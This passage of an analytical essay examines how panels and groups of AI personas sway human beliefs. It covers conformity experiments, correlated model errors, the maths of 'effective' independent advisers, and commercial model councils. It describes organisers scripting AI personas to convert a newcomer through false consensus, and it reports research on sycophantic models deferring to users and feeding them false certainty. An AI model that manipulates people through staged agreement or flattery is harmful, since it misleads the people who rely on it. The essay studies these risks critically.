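| Type of question | What the three agents did | Average absolute change | Net movement towards the opposing side |
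|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | All opposed the participant | 31 | 12 |
| Factual | One opposed, two supported | 24 | 13 |
| Factual | Opposition grew from one to three | 18 | 3 |
| Value | All opposed the participant | 11 | 4 |
| Value | One opposed, two supported | 11 | −2 |
| Value | Opposition grew from one to three | 11 | −5 |

On factual questions, the unanimous group produced the most absolute change in people's views. The change was reliably larger than in the diffusion condition at every measurement, and reliably larger than in the minority condition at the last two. But the unanimous agents did not bring more people round to their view. One dissenter with two agents against it produced about as much net movement as three agents together, and after correcting for multiple comparisons, Lee and Lee found no reliable difference in net movement between the conditions. They describe the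 majority's average net effect as close to zero, which understates a small effect of twelve points in a hundred.

The participants' individual paths were just as mixed. When they faced unanimous opposition on a factual question, 24 per cent moved consistently towards the agents' position, 17 per cent moved consistently away, and the rest moved in both directions. When there was a lone dissenter, 33 per cent moved consistently towards its position and 14 per cent away. Nearly half the people in the majority condition switched sides at least once, compared with about a quarter in the minority condition, but with some 40 people in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

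Even the net movement may be partly due to drift, since people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one when asked again. The experiment had no control group that answered five times without agents present.

The arrangement of the agents made no reliable difference on value questions. Lee and Lee had chosen topics on which few people hold extreme views, yet opinions barely moved. Adopting a faith requires a much larger change than revising a view on tipping, so this result suggests that synthetic congregations may struggle to change people's values. But a faith also makes factual claims that a newcomer often cannot check, such as who wrote a scripture or what a prophet foretold. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a group of personas would have more success in unsettling her beliefs about those claims than in changing what she cares about.

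### How participants explained their own answers

After each discussion, participants said whether social pressure had led them to answer differently from what they believed, which Lee and Lee counted as compliance. They also said whether their belief had changed, which Lee and Lee called "conversion", in Moscovici's narrow sense. Neither rating depended on whether the participant had faced a majority, a lone dissenter or a growing opposition. Both were higher after factual questions than after value questions, and among people with a favourable attitude to AI.

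Participants' average rating was 2.2 for compliance and 4.6 for changed belief, so they were more willing to say that the discussion had changed their minds than that the agents had pressured them. Lee and Lee nevertheless write that many people changed their answers and later insisted that nobody had swayed them. The averages do not rule that out, but they make it doubtful that the typical participant did so.

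Participants trusted the unanimous agents less than the divided ones and found them less likeable and useful. One reason may be that two of the three agents in the minority condition took the participant's side. This cannot be the whole explanation, because participants rated the dissenter only slightly lower than the other two. In written comments, some people found the unanimity repetitive or suspected it was scripted, and one asked, "why is no one raising a counterpoint?" Others said that unanimity made a decision feel safe.

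In another comment from the majority condition, a participant said she felt safe because all the agents had "aligned with what I already thought". This should not have been possible, since the researchers set all three agents against each participant's first answer. Either some agents strayed from their assigned side, or she had adopted the group's view and come to remember it as her own. One comment isn't enough to tell which happened, but the second would be closer to how a congregation influences its members than anything the rating scales measured.

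When agents switched sides in the diffusion condition, some participants took it as a sign that they themselves had missed something, and others found the switches abrupt and confusing.

### Groups that mix people and AI

In Song's and Lee's experiments, each participant was the only human in the conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups with multiple people. Each group had 24 members, of whom 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 were AI agents. The human participants, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were.

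The members played a description game with 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired them at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. Both partners wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. No one told them what to call the figure, so any shared description had to develop through many separate pairings.

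Three agents among 21 people adopted human ways of describing the figure, and the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group did. Agreement fell by 23 per cent with eight agents and by 15 per cent with twelve. It recovered with 18 agents, but that group talked of triangles and squares, whereas the group with three agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' original way of writing than the agents moved towards the people's.

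Chen and colleagues then asked the human players how willing they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to adopt some of the sentences they had seen, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written each one. Willingness was about 0.46 points lower when they believed the writer was an AI. It was 0.23 points higher for each standard deviation closer a sentence was to what the whole group was writing. By those estimates, two standard deviations of closeness would offset the belief that an AI had written the sentence.

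People resisted language they thought was artificial, but only moderately, and a norm could overcome that resistance even when the agents had done most to create the norm. In the group with 18 agents, the resistance seemed to disappear, and people were more willing to adopt sentences they attributed to AI than sentences they attributed to humans. Yet they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did, so they were using words they did not much like, which in a congregation would count as compliance.

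There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Judging by the participant numbers, each condition consisted of a single group, so a difference between conditions may only reflect which people were in each group. The group with 18 agents included only six humans. The players rated the sentences after the game, and their guesses about authorship were not random. A stilted sentence might both put people off and make them suspect an AI, even if knowing the author made no difference. Most importantly, the game paid people to match their partners. When three in four partners are AI agents, anyone who wants the money will learn to write as the agents do, whether or not they believe what they write.

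In groups with eight agents, Chen and colleagues also told the agents either to hold to their own wording or to adapt to their partners, a choice an organiser might face when instructing personas. Agents that held firm had more influence over the ideas in the final description, relative to their influence over its vocabulary, but the group agreed less. When agents adapted, agreement stayed about the same and they lost much of that influence. The influence of the firm agents recalls Moscovici's consistent minority, although here holding firm also reduced agreement.

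### Where the experiments agree and clash

All three experiments suggest that a group can affect people who know or suspect that its members are artificial, whereas the robot studies had suggested that adults would ignore such a group. The questions could explain the different results, since anyone can see which line is longer, but the effect of video games on teenagers is uncertain. The machines could also explain them, since a language model can present arguments and reply to what a person says, while the robots in Asch's experiment could only give answers. No experiment has yet varied the question and the kind of machine separately.

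None of these experiments shows that influence rises steadily with the number of agents. Five agents who opposed a participant were not reliably more persuasive than three, three opponents moved participants no further on net than a lone dissenter did, and adding agents to a human group first raised its agreement and then lowered it. Latané's curve of diminishing returns may still describe artificial majorities, but if so, these samples are too small to show it.

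The findings conflict most clearly on which questions a group of agents can influence. In Song and colleagues' study, several agents shifted people's opinions on a public controversy, seemingly through social pressure. In Lee and Lee's study, the arrangement of the agents mattered for factual claims but hardly at all for values, which looks more like informational influence. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because the topic on which three agents had more influence than one was whether violent games contribute to violence, which is partly a factual question.

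The studies also used different comparisons. Song and colleagues compared several opponents with one opponent alone, while Lee and Lee compared three opponents with one opponent and two allies. Participants' reports of pressure also differed. Those in Song and colleagues' study felt more pressure as the number of agents grew, but those in Lee and Lee's study reported no more compliance under a unanimous majority.

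Neither study included a matching group of humans, so we can't tell whether three AI agents have as much influence as three people or only half as much. The studies also don't show that a group is more persuasive than one highly persuasive AI. The single agent in Song and colleagues' experiment recited prepared arguments and left people slightly further from its position than before, so it is much easier to improve on than the systems that beat debate champions.

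The experiments left out much that matters in conversion. Lee and Lee's sessions lasted about half an hour, Song and colleagues' about 45 minutes, and the 40 rounds of the tangram game would take about 40 minutes at the recommended pace. The researchers did not contact participants weeks later to see whether any effects had lasted. The topics, such as self-driving cars and koalas, did not require anyone to give up friends, a job or Sunday mornings. Participants had no history with the agents and no reason to expect to meet them again, so they could not form the affective bonds that conversion studies found so important.

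The setting also removed a newcomer's simplest defence, which is to leave, because participants had to stay to the end to earn their fee. The woman in the Tuesday group can close the window whenever the others annoy her, and most guests at the Unification Church's workshops went home. The sessions were also comparable to only the first evening of a process that took Miss Lee's first recruits many months. An experiment on conversion would have to let people leave, follow them for months, and ask what they had begun to do differently as well as what they now thought.

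## How much evidence lies in many AI voices that agree

The experiments so far measure how far a group sways people, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out how far it should. Agreement supports a claim only if the people agreeing would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If they would have agreed either way, a listener learns nothing about the claim from their agreement.

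### Five advisers and one question

Suppose the woman in the Tuesday group wants to know whether Paul wrote a certain epistle and starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely. She asks five advisers, each of whom is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time, and all five say yes.

Each adviser is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. If the five reached their answers independently, she can multiply the ratios:

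(0.7 / 0.3)^5 ≈ 69

The odds are then about 69 to 1 that Paul wrote the epistle, a probability of 98.6 per cent. If four of the advisers copied the fifth, she has heard one opinion five times, and the probability is 70 per cent. If an organiser told all five to say yes whatever the evidence, the probability stays at the original 50 per cent.

Usually she won't know whether the five are independent or copies. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely. When all five agree, the chance that their answer is right is 74 per cent. This is lower than the midpoint of 98.6 and 70, which is about 84, because unanimity raises the chance that they are copies from 50 to 85 per cent. Copies always agree, whereas five independent advisers of this quality would all give the same answer only about 17 per cent of the time.

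| How the five came to say yes | Chance that all say yes if it is true | Chance that all say yes if it is false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 16.8% | 0.24% | 98.6% |
| Four copied the fifth | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Even chance of either | 43.4% | 15.1% | 74% |
| All followed a script | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Even a mild suspicion that the advisers are copies makes a large difference. If she puts the chance at one in ten, the probability falls from 98.6 to 87 per cent.

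Now suppose that four advisers say yes and one says no. Copies would all have given the same answer, so she can treat the five as independent. The no cancels one yes, leaving odds of (0.7/0.3)^3, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93 per cent. For someone who suspects copying, a four-to-one split is better evidence than unanimity. The organiser of a synthetic community could therefore make the group more credible by adding a dissenter, but the dissenter would also give the woman an ally.

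Most real advisers are neither perfect copies nor fully independent. They have read some of the same books, so they make some of the same mistakes. When someone averages several estimates, such as five guesses at the year the epistle was written, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

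Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same error variance as the average of the advisers' estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of V, the average of n independent estimates has a variance of V/n, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Shared errors do not cancel, so with correlation r the variance of the average is V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

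At a correlation of 0.6, five or eight advisers count as about 1.5 independent ones, and eight hundred count as just under 1.7. The limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation. The curve that Latané and Wolf fitted to conformity has no such limit, so extra voices may keep influencing people even when they add almost no evidence.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

To apply the formula to AI, one needs to know how strongly language models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten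 options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any link between them.

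Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that subtracts this expected agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

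Two studies from 2026 apply the effective-number formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1 per cent of them. If the models had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

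Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same kind of task count as between four and six independent judges, so people share errors too, though apparently fewer than the models do. However, the comparison favors people because their own majority defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. Some of the models' shared "errors" may also have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. These problems can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the nine models counted as only two judges on a separate test whose answers did not come from such a vote.

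The newest models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error nearly eight times as often as independent judges would have. Five small open models did the task in two formats, making ten judges. The correlation between their errors was only 0.21, and the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. But they were much less accurate, so low correlation alone is not a reason to prefer a set of judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that this effective number of judges measures lost independence and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

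All these tests used questions with an agreed answer. Nobody can measure shared errors about a disputed point of doctrine in the same way, because it has no agreed answer.

### Whether people notice a shared source

People sometimes take account of where agreement comes from. In 1977 the psychologist David Wilder found that an opinion was more persuasive when it came from several separate groups than when it came from the same number of people in a single group. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty (1981) had students watch a fellow student argue for compulsory final exams. The student gave either one argument or three, and three were no more persuasive than one.

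Repetition can still change what people think a group believes. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed 177 students comments from a supposed focus group about preserving open land in New Jersey, then asked them to estimate what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. Students who read one comment from one man estimated 57 per cent, those who read three comments from one man estimated 66 per cent, and those who read the same three comments from three men estimated 72 per cent.

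Weaver and colleagues report that, on average across their experiments, one person repeating a view had 90 per cent of the effect of three people expressing it. That figure appears to compare the estimates themselves, which would have been well above zero anyway. In New Jersey, one person's repetition raised estimates above those of the one-comment group by about three fifths as much as three people did, which is still a large effect given that the two extra comments added no new person's opinion.

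In another experiment, students read a party member's email either once or in three identical copies. Those who saw three copies estimated support within the party at 44 per cent, against 38 per cent for those who saw one. The difference remained among students who correctly said that one person had written a single message, so confusion about who had spoken was not the cause. Weaver and colleagues think that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people mistake familiar opinions for common ones.

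Students could correct for repetition when they already knew where a group stood, but a short distraction could undo the correction. Most Princeton students opposed founding professional schools, and reading one student's case for the schools three times did not raise participants' estimates of support. It did raise them when participants spent about five minutes on an unrelated article before giving their estimates. The woman in the Tuesday group has a week between meetings, which is enough time to forget how few sources a claim had while still remembering the claim.

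These experiments measured beliefs about what other people think. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked whether a shared source affects what people believe about the world. In each of five experiments, 240 people read short texts on a question such as whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles that cited four different experts, and one unfavourable article. A second group read the same mix, but all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read one favourable and one unfavourable article.

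On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read four experts were 15 points more confident that the economy would improve than people who had read one article on each side. People who had read one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference between these two groups was not statistically reliable, and it was no larger among people who remembered the sources best.

Yousif and colleagues also replaced the articles with essays by students with no expertise, because readers might reasonably assume that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials. The result was the same. In another version, they first asked participants whether four articles citing four sources would be more believable than four citing one. Half said yes, but even they did not reliably discount the shared source when they read the articles. The two conditions differed by six points in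 that half, with only about 40 people in each condition, so some of them may have partly discounted it.

Participants mostly corrected for reports that shared a source when the question was whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Reports from several eyewitnesses raised their confidence by 23 points, while several reports from one eyewitness raised it by only four. It is easy to see that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting. This kind of repetition is harder to recognize when the reports concern a forecast or an economic policy, and doctrine is more like a forecast than a sighting in this respect.

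### Eight biographies and one model

If the eight personas in the Tuesday group run on one language model, how much evidence their agreement provides depends on what the organiser told them to do. If they have biographies but no instructions about doctrine, each answers as the model would in that role. They might then disagree, so their agreement could carry some information. How much it carries depends on whether a retired nurse and a young carpenter make different mistakes when the same model produces both.

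Kohli did not test personas and allows that they might change the correlation. Hossain and colleagues had each of their small models do the task in two formats, choosing between two answers and scoring each answer on a scale. On one dataset, a model's errors in the two formats were less alike than the errors of different models, and on another they were more alike. This suggests that we can't assume two personas on one model will make identical errors. But the two formats are quite different tasks, and a new name and life story may change a model's errors much less.

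Research on simulated populations suggests that giving AI personas different biographies varies their answers less than one might expect. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and ran them on eight models. On a personality questionnaire, the personas' answers mostly fell into a few clusters, whereas those of 2,058 real people were spread more evenly. Adding more personas did not close the gap. One model gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of 131 moral scenarios. On every model, the persona's politics explained at most half a per cent of the variation in moral answers.

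The pattern varied between models and tasks, and some models gave quite diverse moral answers. Xiao and colleagues measured variety in answers, which is different from correlation between errors, because people can differ in temperament and still share a false belief. Longer biographies may not help much either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) added 1,200 to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) to each persona while keeping its attributes the same, and the personas' match with human answers barely changed.

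It is generous to assume that eight biographies make one model's errors as varied as those of three leading models from rival companies. Even then, the errors would have a correlation of 0.56, and the eight personas would count as about 1.6 independent advisers.

In a group built to convert someone, the organiser has probably instructed every persona to endorse the doctrine. The personas would then agree whether the doctrine were true or false, so their agreement would be no evidence either way, like the scripted advisers' answer in the table. It also wouldn't show what the underlying model would say without those instructions.

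Agreement in a human congregation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its members have learned from the same preacher and the same books, and many of those who came to disagree have left. But some of what they say has separate origins. If eight people each say that prayer helped them stop drinking, they may be mistaken about the cause, but each is describing their own life and can be asked about it. When eight AI personas tell the same story, no such experience lies behind it, and the organiser could have generated eighty versions as easily.

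The independence argument applies when the woman takes the personas' word for something, but not when she can assess their arguments herself. If a persona points out that the epistle mentions an event that happened after Paul's death, she can check the claim, and its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. Eight personas might raise eight different points, each worth examining once. If the organiser decided the conclusion in advance, the personas' agreement on it adds no evidence beyond those points.

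Different names and biographies help an organiser by hiding the personas' shared source. Weaver's students partly discounted the repetition when they could see that one man had written all three comments, but they could not have done so when the comments carried three names. If the woman knows that the personas are software, she has a reason to discount their agreement, as Song and colleagues think their participants did. But Yousif's participants also knew that the articles shared a source, and most of them still did not take this into account.

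Counting sources properly changes how much one outsider matters. Suppose the model is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time, and its eight personas, which have no instructions about what to answer, all repeat its answer that Paul wrote the epistle. The woman's sister, who is right equally often and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, says he did not. The personas count as one opinion against the sister's, so the probability that Paul wrote the epistle is 50 per cent. If the woman counts them as eight independent voices, she will be more than 99 per cent sure that he did. If the personas were instructed to say that Paul wrote it, her sister's answer is the only evidence, and the probability falls to 30 per cent.

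## Panels of AI advisers for a single decision-maker

An AI panel is a group of AI advisers that answer the same question for one person. For example, a transport minister deciding whether to close a cracked bridge might consult four AI advisers: an engineer, an economist, a lawyer and a public safety specialist. All four might recommend keeping it open until spring. Consensus is the only thing the panel gives him that a congregation would, since nobody is trying to befriend him or change his faith. But if he wrongly keeps the bridge open, everyone who drives across it is at risk.

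### Why four advisers might agree

A minister might ask four AI advisers whether to close a cracked bridge, and all four might recommend keeping it open. They may agree because the crack is harmless. But if their models learned from the same texts, they may all underestimate the same kind of metal fatigue, and if the minister mentioned that a closure would ruin his year, they may all be deferring to him. His chief of staff, who wants the bridge open, may also have written that conclusion into their instructions. The minister would read the same four recommendations in each case, so he can't tell from their agreement alone whether the bridge is safe.

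The decision-maker can't tell from one unanimous answer which explanation is right, but a long record of answers might help. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. In their model, five advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time split three to two on 44 per cent of yes-or-no questions and four to one on 39 per cent. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61 per cent of the time.

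A panel that hardly ever disagrees is therefore suspicious. Five independent advisers with 90 per cent accuracy would all agree on ten questions in a row only about once in 200 tries. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit" if easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy don't explain it. The minister would have trouble ruling out those explanations, since he seldom learns how hard his questions were. He also couldn't tell from a deficit whether the advisers share their training or their instructions.

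Instructions can matter a great deal. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of a compressed spinal cord in the neck. They replayed the same case reports and risk assessments word for word and changed only the prompts of the chair, who made the decision, and the chair's deputy. A chair with no assigned personality chose to operate at once in 57 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent for an autocratic chair and 2 per cent for an avoidant one. The prompts mainly affected timing, since surgery remained the plan in at least 88 per cent of decisions under every prompt.

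The autocratic and avoidant prompts also made the department look more reliable. Three runs of the same case all gave the same decision half the time without a personality, and 85 to 90 per cent of the time with either prompt. But Bai and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 81 to 86 per cent agreement, because a chair who nearly always operates will usually repeat the decision whatever the case. More than half of each prompt's effect on operating at once remained when the prompt described only the chair's temperament, not treatment, so a chief of staff could tilt a panel without writing an instruction such as "keep the bridge open".

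### Fifty predictions with one, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use a panel whose members do not defer to anyone. They recruited 348 adults through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked each to make 50 predictions of one kind. Some judged whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered alone and rated their confidence, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and then answered again.

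The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that classify a case by checking its features one after another. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 per cent, but whose predictions differed on individual cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction. The trees did not receive one another's answers or the participant's as input.

In the first study, 260 people had one, three or five AI advisers. Without advice, they were right 64 per cent of the time. In the income task, accuracy was 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. In the dating task, the medians were 64 per cent with one and 68 per cent with three. Panel size made no reliable difference to accuracy in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task.

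Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels improve accuracy. This holds for two of their three tasks, and the improvement was modest. A participant who copied a single adviser on every case would have scored 70 per cent, more than the typical participant with three advisers scored in the dating task.

The level of agreement among the advisers had a large effect on how often people switched from their first answer to the majority's, but the number of advisers had no reliable effect. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

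| Task | All three agreed | Two against one | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84 | 44 | 88 | 74 | 30 |
| Reoffending | 56 | 28 | 67 | 38 | 21 |
| Dating | 63 | 35 | 65 | 42 | 28 |

Because there were only two possible answers, any adviser who disagreed with the majority agreed with the participant, like the partner who helped Asch's subjects. A single dissenter among five advisers reliably made participants less likely to switch answers in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task.

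A dissenting adviser helped participants who had started with the right answer to keep it. In the income task, these participants kept their answer only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers agreed on a wrong one, but 60 per cent of the time when one of the three dissented. The other tasks showed the same pattern with three advisers, but with five, a single dissenter did not reliably help.

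Dissent could also make people less accurate, because a unanimous panel was often right. In the reoffending task with five advisers, people who had first disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when one adviser dissented. Some of the reliance on unanimous panels was therefore sensible, although Tsuchiya and Baba say that high consensus fosters overreliance. If the minister's first instinct is wrong, a dissenting adviser may encourage him to keep it.

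The experiment cannot show that dissent itself caused all these differences. Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the number of advisers, but whether the advisers agreed depended on the case. The trees probably agreed more often on cases with clear signs, and those signs may also have persuaded participants on a second look.

People became more confident when the advisers all agreed. In the income task with three advisers, confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the advice was unanimous and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when one adviser dissented. A three-to-two split unsettled people the most, and their answers were no more accurate than before they had read any advice.

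Participants reported little pressure, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. One wrote that after repeated opposing views "the majority seemed more correct", which suggests informational influence. Song and colleagues had thought people might ignore agreement among AI agents because they regard the agents as one system. Their topics had no agreed answer, however, and people may care more about how many advisers agree when there is a right answer.

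In the second study, another 88 people had three advisers with photographs, human names and a conversational tone. These advisers were no more persuasive than the plain ones, and participants were no more accurate. People felt more in control of their decisions with the human-like advisers in the income task, and found them more useful in the dating task. One participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy". With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives no reason to think that faces and names would make the minister more likely to follow the advice.

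### Councils on the market

Software companies began offering panels like this to office workers in 2026. In March, Microsoft employee gauravanand (2026) announced Council, a mode for the company's research assistant, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. A model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report on the user's question at the same time. A third model, the judge, then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. According to Microsoft's help page, users can then choose between the reports, or combine them, "with higher confidence".

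The announcement also reports a seven-point gain on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, but for a different feature, Critique, in which one model reviews and improves another's draft. It gives no figure for Council.

Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced its Model Council in February. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, the council sends a question to three models, and another model resolves their conflicts where it can and writes a single answer showing where the models agreed and disagreed. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that any single model has blind spots. Using three models helps with this only if their blind spots differ.

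The idea has spread beyond these companies. *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, describes having several AI agents or perspectives work on one question. Its author is not yet convinced and asks, "Is more better? Maybe they're all biased and bad".

On legal questions, taking a majority vote of several models can be less accurate than asking only the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted those that were right. A user who doesn't know which model is best might still prefer the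 majority answer to that of a model picked at random.

Forecasts are closer to what a minister needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for dependent voices, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so three people would count as roughly two independent forecasters.

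These studies measure whether the models are right, which doesn't show whether seeing them agree helps the reader. Kearney et al. (2026), in *Who Does What?*, note that there is little research on group dynamics in decisions people make with language models.

### How advisers drift towards one another and the user

Microsoft's Council has both models finish their reports before the judge compares them. In other systems, the advisers read one another's answers and revise their own, which can lead them to abandon good answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard mathematics and science questions to teams of ten copies of the same small model. After reading their peers' reasoning, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time, and conformity was high even when they saw only two peers. In the worst case, at least one agent had the right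 answer but the vote did not select it on about 32 per cent of questions. Agents that reconsidered alone did as well or better and used less than half as much text.

Newer models may be less likely to change their answers during discussion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models, most of them recent, discuss 50 political and social questions. At each turn, the model was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies and 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. Yet they chose the same option at the end as at the start more than 92 per cent of the time.

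The two studies used different kinds of question as well as different models, so the age or size of the models may not explain the contrast. But Qian's result means that a designer can make a meeting harmonious or quarrelsome while barely changing the advisers' conclusions. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes prompts that similarly set how readily agents in a debate give way. If the minister reads a transcript in which a lively argument ends in agreement, he may think the recommendation has survived a test.

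The minister can also cause the agreement himself by the way he frames his question. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted the user's framing 97 to 98 per cent of the time. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows that such deference depends on the subject. When researchers gave one model opposite opinions on cats and dogs or tea and coffee, it nearly always agreed with whichever it received. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with one side every time and never with the other. On vegetarianism, it agreed with one side 85 per cent of the time and never with the other, so deference isn't automatic even on questions of opinion. The minister's question, how much risk is acceptable for how much disruption, combines fact and preference, and these results don't show how a model would treat it.

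Returning to the advisers with comments may make them less critical. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), further turns and user feedback increased "truth-bias", a readiness to accept claims as true, by about 11 percentage points across six models.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models how this could go wrong even for a perfectly logical user. The user states an opinion, and the chatbot picks the reply that will most strengthen it. The user takes the reply as impartial evidence, becomes more certain and states the opinion again. After enough rounds, the user may be almost sure of something false, even though the chatbot was not promoting any particular conclusion. Four deferential advisers would give the minister four such replies in each round.

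Giving AI advisers different job titles adds less variety than the titles suggest. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of language models with personas based on clusters of real survey answers began their discussions with more varied views than human groups did. Discussion brought people's preferences more into line with their reasons, but it produced no reliable improvement in the AI groups. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) built personas from 50 real participants and found that models' answers still varied less than people's when the aim was to give different answers.

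### What human advisers can teach

The psychologist Irving Janis studied how capable human advisers reach bad unanimous decisions. His main example in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) was the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers supported the invasion, and it failed within days. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who was in the White House, had written memoranda against the plan but said little in the decisive meetings. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group under stress suppress their doubts to preserve its unity, then mistake one another's silence for agreement. He advised leaders to withhold their preference at the start, set separate groups to work on the same problem, appoint a devil's advocate and hold a second meeting for remaining doubts.

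Critics objected that Janis had picked disasters and then looked for groupthink in them. In 1998, Roderick Kramer used newly available records to argue that political calculation had guided Kennedy more than his advisers' wish for harmony had. Laboratory studies gave little consistent support to the idea that close-knit groups decide badly. But Bai and colleagues note that the studies did find that directive leaders cause groups to consider fewer alternatives and facts. This part of Janis's theory applies most easily to an AI panel, whose members have no friendships with each other but may still follow the leader.

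A devil's advocate is an obvious remedy and easy to add with a prompt, but it may help less than a real dissenter. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who really held a dissenting view with people assigned to argue it. The real dissenters prompted more original thinking. Nemeth also warned that a devil's advocate can leave a group more attached to its first view, because its members feel they have now considered the alternatives.

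An official dissenter can become easy to disregard, as happened in President Johnson's White House. James Thomson, a former official, recounted that Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Everyone knew what Moyers would say, so they could hear him out and continue as before.

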